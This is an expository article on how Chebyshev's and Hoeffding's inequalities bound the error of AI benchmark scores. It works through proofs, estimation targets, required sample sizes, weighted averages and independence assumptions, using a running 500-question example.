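# Chebyshev and Hoeffding bounds on benchmark scores: what they guarantee and when they apply

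## What does a benchmark score estimate?

A benchmark is a collection of questions for testing AI models, together with a rule for grading the answers. The published score is usually the average grade. Chebyshev's inequality and Hoeffding's inequality bound the probability that such an average falls more than a given distance from its expected value. Neither requires knowing the shape of the distribution of grades, which makes both attractive to people who evaluate models. But which expected value the score estimates depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

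Very small differences in score can determine who wins prize money. Pavão, in *How to judge a competition*, describes a wheat-detection contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, in which the top three entrants shared $15,000 and third place beat fourth by 0.0001. To tell whether a lead that small reflects a better model or test data that happened to favor it, we need to know how much the scores would have changed with a different random sample of test data.

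### The basic terms

A question is any unit that gets its own grade, such as a maths problem, a programming task or a prompt. A run is one attempt by a model at one question. If the grades on n questions are X₁, …, Xₙ, the measured score is their average, X̄ = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n. Under the most common grading rule, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the measured score is the fraction of answers that are correct.

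The expected value of a random quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. If a right answer is graded 1 and a wrong answer 0, a model that gets a question right with probability p has an expected grade of p on that question. The variance is the expected squared distance from the expected value. The variance of this grade is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.16 at p = 0.8, and zero when p is 0 or 1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the grade.

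Two grades are independent if learning one of them does not change the probabilities for the other. The variances of independent grades add, so the sum of n such grades, each with variance σ², has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so Var(X̄) = σ²/n. The standard deviation of the measured score, called the standard error, is therefore σ/√n, which halves when the number of questions quadruples.

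A confidence interval is a range around the measured score, computed from the data by a fixed procedure. Its half-width is the distance from the measured score to either end, in percentage points. The failure probability, δ, is the highest probability of missing the target that the evaluator will accept, so a 95% interval has δ = 0.05. Coverage is how often intervals from the same procedure would contain the target if the whole evaluation were repeated many times. The 95% describes the procedure, but people commonly misread it as the probability that a particular interval contains the target, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Stating that probability requires a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from a prior belief about where the target lies.

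"Repetitions of the whole exercise" could mean drawing new questions, running the model again on the same questions, or running it on a different part of a large benchmark. In each case, the measured score varies around a different value and by a different amount.

### Three targets

The most ambitious target is the model's expected score over a whole population of questions, of which the benchmark holds only a sample: every grade-school word problem somebody might write, say, and not just the ones in the file. Call this the population score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the assumption behind it. Suppose that the questions came by independent random draws from a super-population, which is hypothetical, infinite and unseen. The score on question i then splits into two parts,

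sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the model's expected score on that particular question and εᵢ is whatever chance added or took away on the run in hand. The target μ is the average of x over the super-population. The variance of the measured score splits in the same way:

Var(X̄) = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n.

Var(x) measures how much the model's chance of answering correctly differs from question to question. E[σᵢ²] is the variance from the model's own randomness, averaged over questions.

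Miller's assumption that questions are drawn at random from a super-population lets evaluators treat a result on particular items as evidence about an underlying skill, and it provides the independence that the formula needs. In practice, benchmark developers write, collect and filter their questions, and the resulting set may or may not resemble a random sample. Evaluators still make the assumption. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, treats its tasks as draws from a hypothetical super-population of such tasks, runs each one three times, and calculates its standard error from the variance between tasks plus the variance within them.

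A more modest target is the fixed-question score, which is the average score the model would get on exactly these questions over endlessly many runs. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a model may answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers the fixed-question score the wrong target for most benchmarks, because people care about the ability behind the score. Wang allows exceptions, such as a driving-theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems that people want solved. Such exceptions are probably more common than Wang suggests. For example, a company checking whether an update has made its model worse at 500 routine internal tasks has good reason to care about those particular tasks.

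NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a report from the US standards agency, calls the population score "generalized accuracy" and the fixed-question score "benchmark accuracy." NIST lets evaluators choose which to estimate but wants them to state their choice.

The remaining target is the full-benchmark score, which an evaluator estimates from a subset of the questions when the benchmark is too expensive to run in full. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) treats the benchmark as a fixed, finite population. The model's outcome on each question, right or wrong, is fixed but unknown until someone runs it, and the only randomness is in which questions the evaluator picks. Wu and colleagues prefer this target partly because curated benchmarks often include adversarial and edge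 cases and so need not represent any wider population. Another advantage is that a random number generator picks the questions to run, so the evaluator need not assume anything about where the benchmark's questions came from.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) describes a typical case in which a system is run on 40 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. The target is the system's success rate over all 500. Running all 500 tasks eliminates the error relative to this target, but uncertainty about the population score remains. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) makes the same point with MMLU, a collection of 14,042 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. It uses one set of graded answers to examine how reliable the overall score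 is and how well a random subset would have predicted it, two problems that require different bounds.

### One data set, several uncertainties

Wang illustrates the difference between the targets with a model that answers 100 true-or-false questions, gets 50 right, and would give the same answers on every run. Its fixed-question score is 50%, with no uncertainty. But its count of correct answers would vary across other sets of 100 questions from the same population, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions. Wang concludes that a second model with 52 right on the same questions is not reliably better, even though neither model's answers are random.

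Suppose the 100 questions were a random half of a 200-question benchmark. The results on half the benchmark are already known, so the standard error of the estimated full-benchmark score falls from 5 points to 5 × √(1 − 100/200), or about 3.5 points.

If the model's answers vary between runs, its fixed-question score has a nonzero standard error. At the other extreme, a model tosses a coin on every question and happens to get 50 of 100 right. Its fixed-question score has a standard error of 5 points, so another run on the same questions could easily give 45 or 55. Miller works through a case in between, in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The total variance of 1/4 per question then divides into 1/12 from the questions and 1/6 from the runs, so the fixed-question standard error is √((1/6)/100), or 4.1 points.

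| Standard error, in percentage points | Same answers on every run | Chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Coin toss on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population score | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fixed-question score | 0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Full-benchmark score (100 of 200 run) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

An evaluator with one run per question sees 50 ones and 50 zeros in every column and cannot tell which column applies. The textbook formula for the standard error of a fraction, √(X̄(1 − X̄)/n), gives 5.0 percentage points in every case. This is correct for the population score, but for the fixed-question score it is an upper bound, well above the true value for any model whose answers vary little between runs. NIST found the same pattern with real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where intervals from the simple formula were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for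 benchmark accuracy. The same data can therefore show a significant difference between two models on the test's own questions but no significant difference on the wider population of similar questions.

The gap between the two standard errors depends on the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten full runs of SWE-bench Verified for each of twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words). One coding model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% over ten runs on the same 500 tasks. Its scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, which is the standard error of a single run as an estimate of the fixed-question score. As an estimate of the population score, a single run would have a standard error of √(0.314 × 0.686/500), or 2.1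 points, treating the tasks as independent draws. Quoting the run-to-run figure as the uncertainty about the model's coding ability would therefore understate that uncertainty by about half.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make the fixed-question score certain either. Details such as rounding in the arithmetic and how servers batch requests still change the output, even though in theory the model always picks its most likely next word at that setting. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded scores from 19.8% to 25.2% for one model at temperature zero on the same tasks.

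Noise from runs can exceed the variation between questions when the quantity of interest is the difference between two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels much of the variation between questions. Wang compared models in pairs across many benchmarks and found that the noise from runs was typically larger than the question variation that remained.

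### The running example

Suppose a model correctly answers 400 of the 500 questions in a benchmark, and the questions were drawn independently from their population. The measured score of 80% estimates the unknown population score μ. The failure probability is δ = 0.05.

The usual 95% interval for such a score relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent grades is approximately normally distributed. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Here the score's estimated standard deviation, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, so the interval extends 3.5 points on either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

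A concentration inequality gives an upper bound on the probability that a random quantity, such as an average, falls more than a given distance from its expected value. The bound holds for any number of questions and for every distribution that meets the inequality's conditions. The normal approximation becomes exact only as the number of questions approaches infinity, so on a small benchmark, a "95%" interval based on it can contain the expected value less than 95% of the time.

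For the running example, the task is to find a half-width t, as small as possible, for which a theorem guarantees

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 0.05.

The answer depends on what the evaluator can justifiably assume about the 500 grades besides their independence. Chebyshev's inequality requires an upper limit on their variance, and Hoeffding's requires the lowest and highest possible grades for a question.

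## How does Chebyshev's inequality bound the error?

Chebyshev's bound on the error of an average takes three short steps to prove.

### From Markov's inequality to a half-width

The first step is Markov's inequality. If Y is a random quantity that is never negative, and a is any positive number, then

P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a.

Because Y is never negative, its expected value is at least the contribution from outcomes where Y ≥ a, which is at least a × P(Y ≥ a). For example, if passengers wait five minutes for a bus on average, at most a quarter of them can wait 20 minutes or more.

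The second step applies Markov's inequality to a squared deviation. Let X have expected value μ. The squared deviation (X − μ)² is never negative, and its expected value is the variance of X. It reaches t² exactly when X lies at least t away from μ. Putting a = t² therefore gives Chebyshev's inequality:

P(|X − μ| ≥ t) ≤ Var(X)/t².

The third step replaces X with the measured score X̄, whose variance is σ²/n when the n grades are independent and each has variance σ²:

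P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the failure probability δ and solving for t gives the half-width,

t = σ/√(nδ).

Since σ/√n is the standard error, the half-width is 1/√δ standard errors. At δ = 0.05, this is 4.47 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for the normal approximation.

The French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé published the inequality in 1853, already in the form for averages. Teachers still use his proof, according to Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*. The Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev rediscovered the inequality in 1867. The journal that published his paper in French reprinted Bienaymé's immediately before it. Bingham (2021), in *The life, work and legacy of P. L. Chebyshev*, finds it remarkable that the inequality was nevertheless named after Chebyshev.

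### Replacing the unknown variance with its largest possible value

The half-width depends on σ, which the evaluator does not know. For right-or-wrong grading, σ² = μ(1 − μ), so σ depends on μ, the number the evaluator is trying to estimate.

A known range of grades is enough to bound the variance. If every grade lies between 0 and 1, no grade is more than 1/2 away from the midpoint, so the expected squared distance from the midpoint is at most 1/4. The variance is the expected squared distance from the expected value, and no other fixed point gives a smaller one, so the variance is also at most 1/4. This is a case of Popoviciu's inequality, which limits the variance of any quantity between a and b to (b − a)²/4. The variance reaches that limit only when half the probability is at each end of the range, as when a model has an even chance of getting each question right.

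In the running example, with 400 of 500 questions correct and δ = 0.05, the worst-case value σ = 0.5 gives

t = 0.5/√(500 × 0.05) = 0.5/5 = 0.10.

The interval runs from 70% to 90%. If the evaluator knew that the variance was 0.16, the half-width would be 0.4/5, or 8 points, compared with 3.5 points under the normal approximation.

Solving for n instead gives the number of questions that guarantees a half-width of ε:

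n = 1/(4δε²).

At 95% confidence, Chebyshev's inequality requires 2,000 questions for a half-width of 5 points and 50,000 for a half-width of 1 point. A formula that Pavão recommends for test-set size scales the same way, requiring 100 times as many examples for each extra decimal place of precision. Pavão also quotes a 1998 rule of thumb from Guyon and colleagues that sets the number of test examples at 100 divided by the best model's error rate. If that model gets 20% of its answers wrong, the rule gives 500 questions, the size of the running example, for which Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only ±10 points.

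High confidence is especially expensive. The table uses the worst-case variance throughout.

| Failure probability δ | Normal half-width, 500 questions | Chebyshev half-width, 500 questions | Questions for ±5 points by Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.4 points | 10.0 points | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 points | 22.4 points | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 7.4 points | 70.7 points | 100,000 |

An example in Seneta's history shows how much using the variance alone increases the required sample size. The task is to estimate a success probability of 0.6 to within 2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of a larger error. A bound that Chebyshev published in 1846 for counts of successes in independent trials requires 12,242 trials. Chebyshev's inequality requires about 600,000, even with the variance known to be 0.24.

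### Uncorrelated scores are enough

The bound requires a finite variance. Any grade with a known range has one, but a metric with no upper limit, such as the time a model takes to finish a task, may not.

It also needs the variance of the average to equal σ²/n, and for that the grades do not have to be fully independent. The covariance of two grades is the expected product of their deviations from their own expected values. It is positive when the two tend to be high together or low together. For any n grades with finite variances,

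Var(X̄) = (1/n²) × [Σ Var(Xᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)],

where the second sum runs over every pair of different questions. Independent grades have zero covariance, but so do some dependent ones. Suppose that a model's grades on two questions are separate fair coin tosses, and that it gets a third question right only when it gets exactly one of the first two right. Any two of the three grades are independent of each other, yet any two of them determine the third. Chebyshev's inequality applies to these grades without any change, whereas Hoeffding's narrower bound, in its standard form, requires full independence.

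The grades also don't need to share one distribution. If their distributions differ, the average variance replaces σ², and the target becomes the average of the expected grades. The bound therefore also covers the fixed-question score, where each question has its own chance of being answered correctly.

When the covariances are not zero, the first two steps of the proof still hold and only Var(X̄) changes. An evaluator who knows the covariances, or can put an upper limit on their sum, still has a valid half-width, √(Var(X̄)/δ). The effect can be large. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If every grade has variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation r, then

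Var(X̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

In the running example, a correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of questions multiplies the variance by 5.99 and widens the half-width from 10 points to 24.5. The increase is large because the 500 questions form 124,750 pairs, and each pair adds a small covariance.

### Why the sample variance cannot stand in for σ²

Chebyshev's inequality is a theorem about the true variance. An evaluator who estimates the variance from the data, as 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and reports ±8 points may get an estimate below the true variance, and the interval is then too narrow for the guarantee to hold. According to Seneta, Laplace made a similar substitution in 1814, when he used the observed fraction in place of the unknown probability in an interval based on the normal approximation.

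A sample with no failures is the extreme case. Suppose a model's population score is 99.9%. It answers all 500 questions correctly with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Every grade is then 1, so the sample variance is zero and the nominal 95% interval shrinks to the single point 100%. The interval therefore misses the population score about 61% of the time, although its nominal failure probability is 5%.

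Bowyer and colleagues point out that intervals based on the central limit theorem collapse in the same way, and they found this in practice on a 20-question benchmark of tool use. Also estimating covariances from the data does not prevent the collapse. The formula they examine for clustered questions sums products of the grades' deviations from the measured score, and those deviations are all zero when every answer is correct.

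Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, also warn that plugging in estimates can give unreliable results. They build on a 1984 version of the inequality by Saw and colleagues, which is valid with a sample mean and sample variance. But that version bounds how far the next draw will fall from the sample mean, and an evaluator wants to know how far the sample mean is from the target. In the running example, the bound means that the grade on a 501st question will probably lie within about 1.8 of the measured score, which is no use because the grade can only be 0 or 1.

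For grades between 0 and 1 there is a valid way to benefit from a high or low score. Such a grade is never smaller than its own square, so its variance is at most μ(1 − μ). The evaluator can go through every possible value of μ, use the largest variance that goes with it, and keep the values that satisfy

|X̄ − μ| ≤ √(μ(1 − μ)/(nδ)).

This set excludes the true μ only if the measured score differs from μ by more than Chebyshev's half-width, which happens with probability at most δ. For 400 correct answers out of 500, the set runs from 70.9% to 86.8%. It is about as wide as the interval with the plugged-in variance, but it still has the guarantee. For 500 correct out of 500, the set runs from 96.2% to 100%.

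The method depends on knowing the range of the scores. Catoni (2010) notes in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* that an evaluator who knows only that the variance is finite cannot compute a confidence interval from the data. Rare but enormous scores could be shifting the expected value without any of them appearing in the sample.

### One-sided limits

Sometimes only one direction matters, for example when a model has to reach a minimum score before release. The evaluator then needs a lower limit for the target, and the only error to guard against is a measured score that came out too high. Cantelli's inequality covers this case:

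P(X − μ ≥ t) ≤ Var(X)/(Var(X) + t²).

The proof adds a constant u ≥ 0 to the deviation before squaring it. If X − μ is at least t, then (X − μ + u)² is at least (t + u)², which by Markov's inequality has probability at most (Var(X) + u²)/(t + u)². Choosing u = Var(X)/t minimizes this bound and gives Cantelli's result.

The lower limit is σ√((1 − δ)/(nδ)) below the measured score. In the running example, with the worst-case variance, this distance is 9.7 points, so the lower limit is 70.3%, compared with 70% for the two-sided interval. The gain is small because Chebyshev's inequality must also hold for distributions that put nearly all of their extreme values on one side. A two-sided interval built from two Cantelli limits, each with failure probability δ/2, would be wider than Chebyshev's, extending 6.24 standard errors on each side instead of 4.47.

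### When the bound is exact

For a single random quantity, Chebyshev's inequality cannot be improved without further assumptions. *Topics in Ramsey Theory* (2014) gives a distribution that attains the bound, in which X equals a with probability p, −a with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 0 and the variance is 2pa², so the inequality limits the probability of a deviation of a or more to 2p, which is the actual probability. Markov's inequality, applied to the squared deviation, holds with equality here because the squared deviation is always either 0 or a².

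To behave like this, the measured score in the running example would have to equal the target 95% of the time and miss by exactly 10 points the other 5%. An average of 500 independent right-or-wrong grades instead clusters around the target, with larger misses rapidly becoming less likely. For a model with an even chance of answering each question correctly, the measured score misses by 10 points or more about once in 100,000 evaluations, while Chebyshev's inequality allows up to once in 20.

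Averages can come close to the bound, but only under conditions that ordinary benchmark grades do not meet, such as very rare, very large scores. Catoni proves that for any number of independent draws there is a distribution whose average strays almost as far as Chebyshev's inequality permits, reaching at least 93% of the half-width with 500 draws and δ = 0.05. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, therefore call the bound "essentially the best that one can hope for" from an ordinary average when only the variance is known to be finite. But the distribution has to change with the number of draws. To match the worst-case variance of 1/4 with 500 questions, nearly every score would have to be zero and an occasional one about 47 or −47. A single score that large could pull the average far from the true mean, which no single grade between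 0 and 1 can do.

The other route is dependence that doesn't show up in the covariances. For example, nine fair coins have 511 different non-empty subsets, so each of 511 questions can be assigned its own subset. The coins are tossed once, and a question scores 1 if its subset shows an odd number of heads and 0 otherwise. Every question has an even chance of scoring 1, and every pair of grades is independent, so all the covariances are zero. Yet there is a 1 in 512 chance that all nine coins land tails, which makes the measured score zero, 50 points below its expected value. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a miss that large to 1 in 511. If the grades were fully independent, the probability would be 1 in 2⁵¹⁰. Hoeffding's inequality can give much narrower intervals because its conditions, a known range and full independence, rule out both routes.

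## How does Hoeffding's inequality bound the error?

Chebyshev's proof applies Markov's inequality to the squared deviation. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding applied it to an exponential of the deviation instead. An exponential grows much faster than a square, so limiting its expected value puts a much lower bound on the probability of a large deviation. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of the bounds.

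### The proof

Suppose the grades X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and each lies between a and b. Let μᵢ be the expected value of Xᵢ, let μ be the average of the μᵢ, and let S = Σ(Xᵢ − μᵢ) be the total deviation. The measured score exceeds μ by at least t exactly when S is at least nt.

Now choose any positive number λ. Because e^(λs) increases with s, S reaches nt exactly when e^(λS) reaches e^(λnt). The exponential is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives

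P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt) × E[e^(λS)].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent quantities the expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values. Therefore

E[e^(λS)] = E[e^(λ(X₁ − μ₁))] × … × E[e^(λ(Xₙ − μₙ))].

Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor:

E[e^(λ(Xᵢ − μᵢ))] ≤ exp(λ²(b − a)²/8).

To prove the lemma, let L(λ) be the logarithm of the left-hand side. L is zero at λ = 0, and its slope there is the expected deviation, which is also zero. Its second derivative at λ is the variance the grade would have if we multiplied the probability of each outcome x by e^(λx) and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. The reweighted grade still lies between a and b, so by Popoviciu's inequality its variance is at most (b − a)²/4. Integrating this bound twice from zero shows that L(λ) is at most λ²(b − a)²/8.

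Multiplying the n factors together gives

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt + nλ²(b − a)²/8).

This holds for every positive λ, so we can use the one that makes the bound smallest. The exponent is a quadratic in λ with its minimum at λ = 4t/(b − a)², and substituting that value gives

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²).

The same argument applied to −Xᵢ bounds misses in the other direction. By the union bound, the chance of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their chances, so a two-sided bound is twice as large:

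P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the half-width,

t = (b − a)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

### How many questions a given half-width requires

Right-or-wrong grades have b − a = 1. For 500 questions and δ = 0.05, the half-width is √(ln(40)/1000) = 0.061, so a measured score of 80% has a 95% interval from 73.9% to 86.1%. Chebyshev's inequality with the worst-case variance gave ±10 points.

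The formula uses no estimate from the data, so an evaluator can compute the half-width before running the model. For the same reason, the interval does not shrink to a single point when every answer is correct. For 500 correct answers out of 500, it runs from 93.9% to 100%.

Solving for n instead shows that, for grades between 0 and 1, n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) questions guarantee a half-width of ε. The table compares this number with the number Chebyshev's inequality requires under the worst-case variance.

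| Half-width | Hoeffding, 95% | Chebyshev, 95% | Hoeffding, 99.9% | Chebyshev, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 738 | 2,000 | 1,521 | 100,000 |
| ±3 points | 2,050 | 5,556 | 4,223 | 277,778 |
| ±1 point | 18,445 | 50,000 | 38,005 | 2,500,000 |

Few benchmarks have enough questions for the bottom row. Even with MMLU's 14,042 questions, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only ±1.1 points at 95% confidence, assuming the questions were independent.

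Published sample sizes are sometimes too small because they come from the one-sided inequality. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, says that ±1 point requires roughly 15,000 test examples, compared with 10,000 by the normal approximation. But 15,000 examples guarantee only 90% confidence against errors in both directions, since the 95% guarantee covers just one direction. *Evaluation of Learning Algorithms*, a chapter of course notes on Northeastern University's website, makes the same mistake in its half-width formula, which has ln(1/δ) where the two-sided bound needs ln(2/δ).

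A one-sided limit uses the formula with ln(1/δ). In the running example, it gives a margin of 5.5 points, so an evaluator who only needs to show that a model is good enough can report a 95% lower limit of 74.5%, compared with 70.3% from Cantelli's inequality.

Dive into Deep Learning also includes an exercise on how many samples are needed to estimate a model's error to within 0.0001 with more than 99.9% probability. The two-sided formula gives about 380 million samples. A difference of 0.0001 separated third place from fourth in the wheat-detection contest.

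### Why high confidence costs so little

Dividing δ by ten multiplies the number of questions in Chebyshev's formula by ten. In Hoeffding's formula, it adds ln(10)/(2ε²) questions, or about 460 for a half-width of 5 points, regardless of the starting value of δ.

The difference comes from how fast each bound falls as the miss gets larger. Chebyshev's bound is proportional to 1/t², so doubling the miss only divides the bound by four. Doubling the miss raises Hoeffding's one-sided bound to its fourth power. In the running example, Hoeffding's bound on each side is 0.025 at 6.1 points and 0.0000004 at 12.1 points. As δ shrinks, Chebyshev's half-width grows in proportion to 1/√δ, whereas Hoeffding's grows only in proportion to √ln(2/δ).

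Hoeffding's bound can fall this fast because each grade can move the average by at most 1/n of the grade's range. A large miss therefore requires many grades to deviate in the same direction, which is unlikely when the grades are independent because their probabilities multiply. For a miss of 10 points or more on 500 questions, Hoeffding's bound is about 1 in 11,000, and Chebyshev's is 1 in 20.

### When Chebyshev's interval is narrower

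Both half-widths are proportional to 1/√n, so which one is smaller does not depend on the number of questions. With the worst-case variance of 1/4, Chebyshev's is smaller when 1/(4δ) < ln(2/δ)/2, which happens when the failure probability δ is above about 0.23. This corresponds to a confidence level below about 77%, which hardly anyone would report.

A small variance changes the comparison, because Chebyshev's half-width shrinks with the variance and Hoeffding's does not. If the evaluator knows σ², Chebyshev's is smaller whenever

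σ² < δ ln(2/δ)/2.

At δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.092. A right-or-wrong grade has a variance below that if the model's accuracy is above about 90% or below about 10%. The range of accuracies where Chebyshev's bound is tighter shrinks quickly at higher confidence, with the upper threshold rising to 97.3% at δ = 0.01 and 99.6% at δ = 0.001.

An evaluator rarely knows the variance, but the method that tests every possible μ does not need it, because it uses the largest variance each μ allows. For 500 questions at 95% confidence, the two methods compare as follows.

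| Correct answers | Hoeffding | Chebyshev, checking every μ |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 73.9% to 86.1% | 70.9% to 86.8% |
| 475 | 88.9% to 100% | 88.7% to 97.9% |
| 500 | 93.9% to 100% | 96.2% to 100% |

The evaluator can keep only the values that lie in both intervals without raising the failure probability. Each method excludes the true μ only if the measured score is further from μ than that method's half-width at μ, so the overlap excludes μ only if the distance exceeds the smaller half-width. The theorem that gives that half-width limits the probability of this to δ. With 475 correct answers, the overlap runs from 88.9% to 97.9%.

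Hoeffding's lemma ignores the score because it uses Popoviciu's limit, which assumes the largest variance the range permits. Hoeffding also proved a tighter inequality for a known expected value, which Loper and Regier (2025), in *A new tail bound for the sum of bounded independent random variables*, describe as less well known. For independent grades between 0 and 1 it is

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ [(μ/(μ + t))^(μ + t) × ((1 − μ)/(1 − μ − t))^(1 − μ − t)]ⁿ.

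The evaluator does not know μ, but can use this version to test a particular value of it. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its population score is above 75%, and the model scores 80% on 500 questions. If the population score were exactly 75%, the standard inequality would limit the chance of a measured score of 80% or more to 8.2%. The tighter version limits it to 3.0%, below the usual 5% threshold. Exact calculations for right-or-wrong grades, and bounds that put the variance inside the exponential, narrow the interval further.

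### What the grades must satisfy

The proof requires only that the grades are independent and that every grade falls within a bounded range. The grades need not share one distribution, although *Evaluation of Learning Algorithms* states the inequality only for identically distributed grades. Hoeffding's inequality therefore also covers the fixed-question score, as Chebyshev's does, provided that the runs are independent.

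Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers a model that attempts a fixed set of problems many times, where each problem has its own probability of a correct answer. A useful measure is the share of problems that the model gets right in at least k of its runs. This share is an average of 0s and 1s, one for each problem, and Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged even though the probability of a 1 varies between problems. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, another common distribution-free method, bounds the error of a whole distribution curve at once. However, its usual constant comes from a proof for identically distributed data, and Ye lists its validity for fixed problems as unproven.

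For the fixed-question score, the guarantee can be very loose. A model that gives the same answers on every run has no error, yet Hoeffding's half-width for 500 questions is still 6.1 points. Intervals were also loose in Ye's simulations, where every method with a finite-sample guarantee, including those based on Hoeffding's inequality, covered the target in every repetition, though a 95% interval needs to cover it in only 95% of them. The usual alternative, a bootstrap that resamples the observed results, fell short of its stated coverage in 41 of 135 simulated settings.

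The range has to come from the grading rule. Suppose graders mark 500 essays from 0 to 10 and all the marks fall between 7 and 9. The half-width is 0.61 marks, based on the full range of 10. Using the observed range of 2 would give 0.12 marks, but the theorem doesn't justify that figure because other essays from the same population might get a mark of 2. The marks can have any distribution within the range. Hoeffding showed that, for a given range and expected value, the expected exponential is largest when every grade is at one end or the other, so partial credit never makes the bound less reliable.

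Independence is usually an assumption about how the data were collected. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many pairs of answers are needed to estimate how often a model's ranking agrees with a reference ranking. It assumes that the pairs are sampled independently and cautions that the bound does not cover problems such as wrong labels or contaminated data.

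### Weighted averages

The proof also works when the grades have different ranges. If Xᵢ lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, its factor is at most exp(λ²(bᵢ − aᵢ)²/8), and multiplying the factors adds up the squared ranges. For the sum Sₙ of the grades, MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the result as

P(|Sₙ − E[Sₙ]| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

Many benchmarks report a weighted average, ΣwᵢXᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. If each grade lies between 0 and 1, the term wᵢXᵢ has range wᵢ, and the half-width is

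t = √(ln(2/δ) × Σwᵢ²/2).

The half-width for a weighted average score is the ordinary half-width for 1/Σwᵢ² questions, which equals n when the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. The evaluator must fix the weights before seeing the grades.

Suppose the 500 questions in the running example are 400 short ones and 100 long ones, and the headline score is the plain average of the two subscores. Each short question then has a weight of 0.5/400 and each long one 0.5/100, so Σwᵢ² = 0.003125. The benchmark gives the same guarantee as 320 equally weighted questions, and the half-width grows from 6.1 to 7.6 points. If only 20 of the 500 were long and they still carried half the weight, the guarantee would match that of 77 equally weighted questions, with a half-width of 15.5 points. Adding more short questions would barely reduce it. The worst-case Chebyshev half-width grows by the same factor,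 so weighting does not change which bound is narrower.

Loper and Regier extend Hoeffding's tighter inequality to unequal ranges. Their bound has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by minimizing a convex function of two variables. They tested it on sums of 200 independent quantities whose randomly chosen ranges added up to 1, which is equivalent to a benchmark of 200 questions with random weights. For expected scores of 80%, 90% and 95%, the new bound on the probability of an error of a given size was often orders of magnitude smaller than the standard bound. Like the version for equal ranges, it requires a hypothesized expected value, so it is best suited to testing whether a weighted score exceeds a threshold.

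### The step that needs independence

The proof uses independence in only one step, when it replaces the expected value of the product with the product of the expected values. TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality* describes this step as the factorization of the moment generating function, which is E[e^(λX)] as a function of λ. Markov's inequality doesn't require independence, and neither does the lemma, which applies to each grade separately.

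Zero correlation is not enough for this step. In the earlier example of 511 questions graded by nine coin tosses, every pair of grades is independent, but all the grades are zero together with probability 1/512. To bound the probability of a miss below the target, the proof uses the expected value of e^(−λS). At λ = 1 it is about e²⁴⁹, because the all-zero outcome contributes e^255.5 × 1/512. The lemma and the factorization together would bound it by e⁶⁴.

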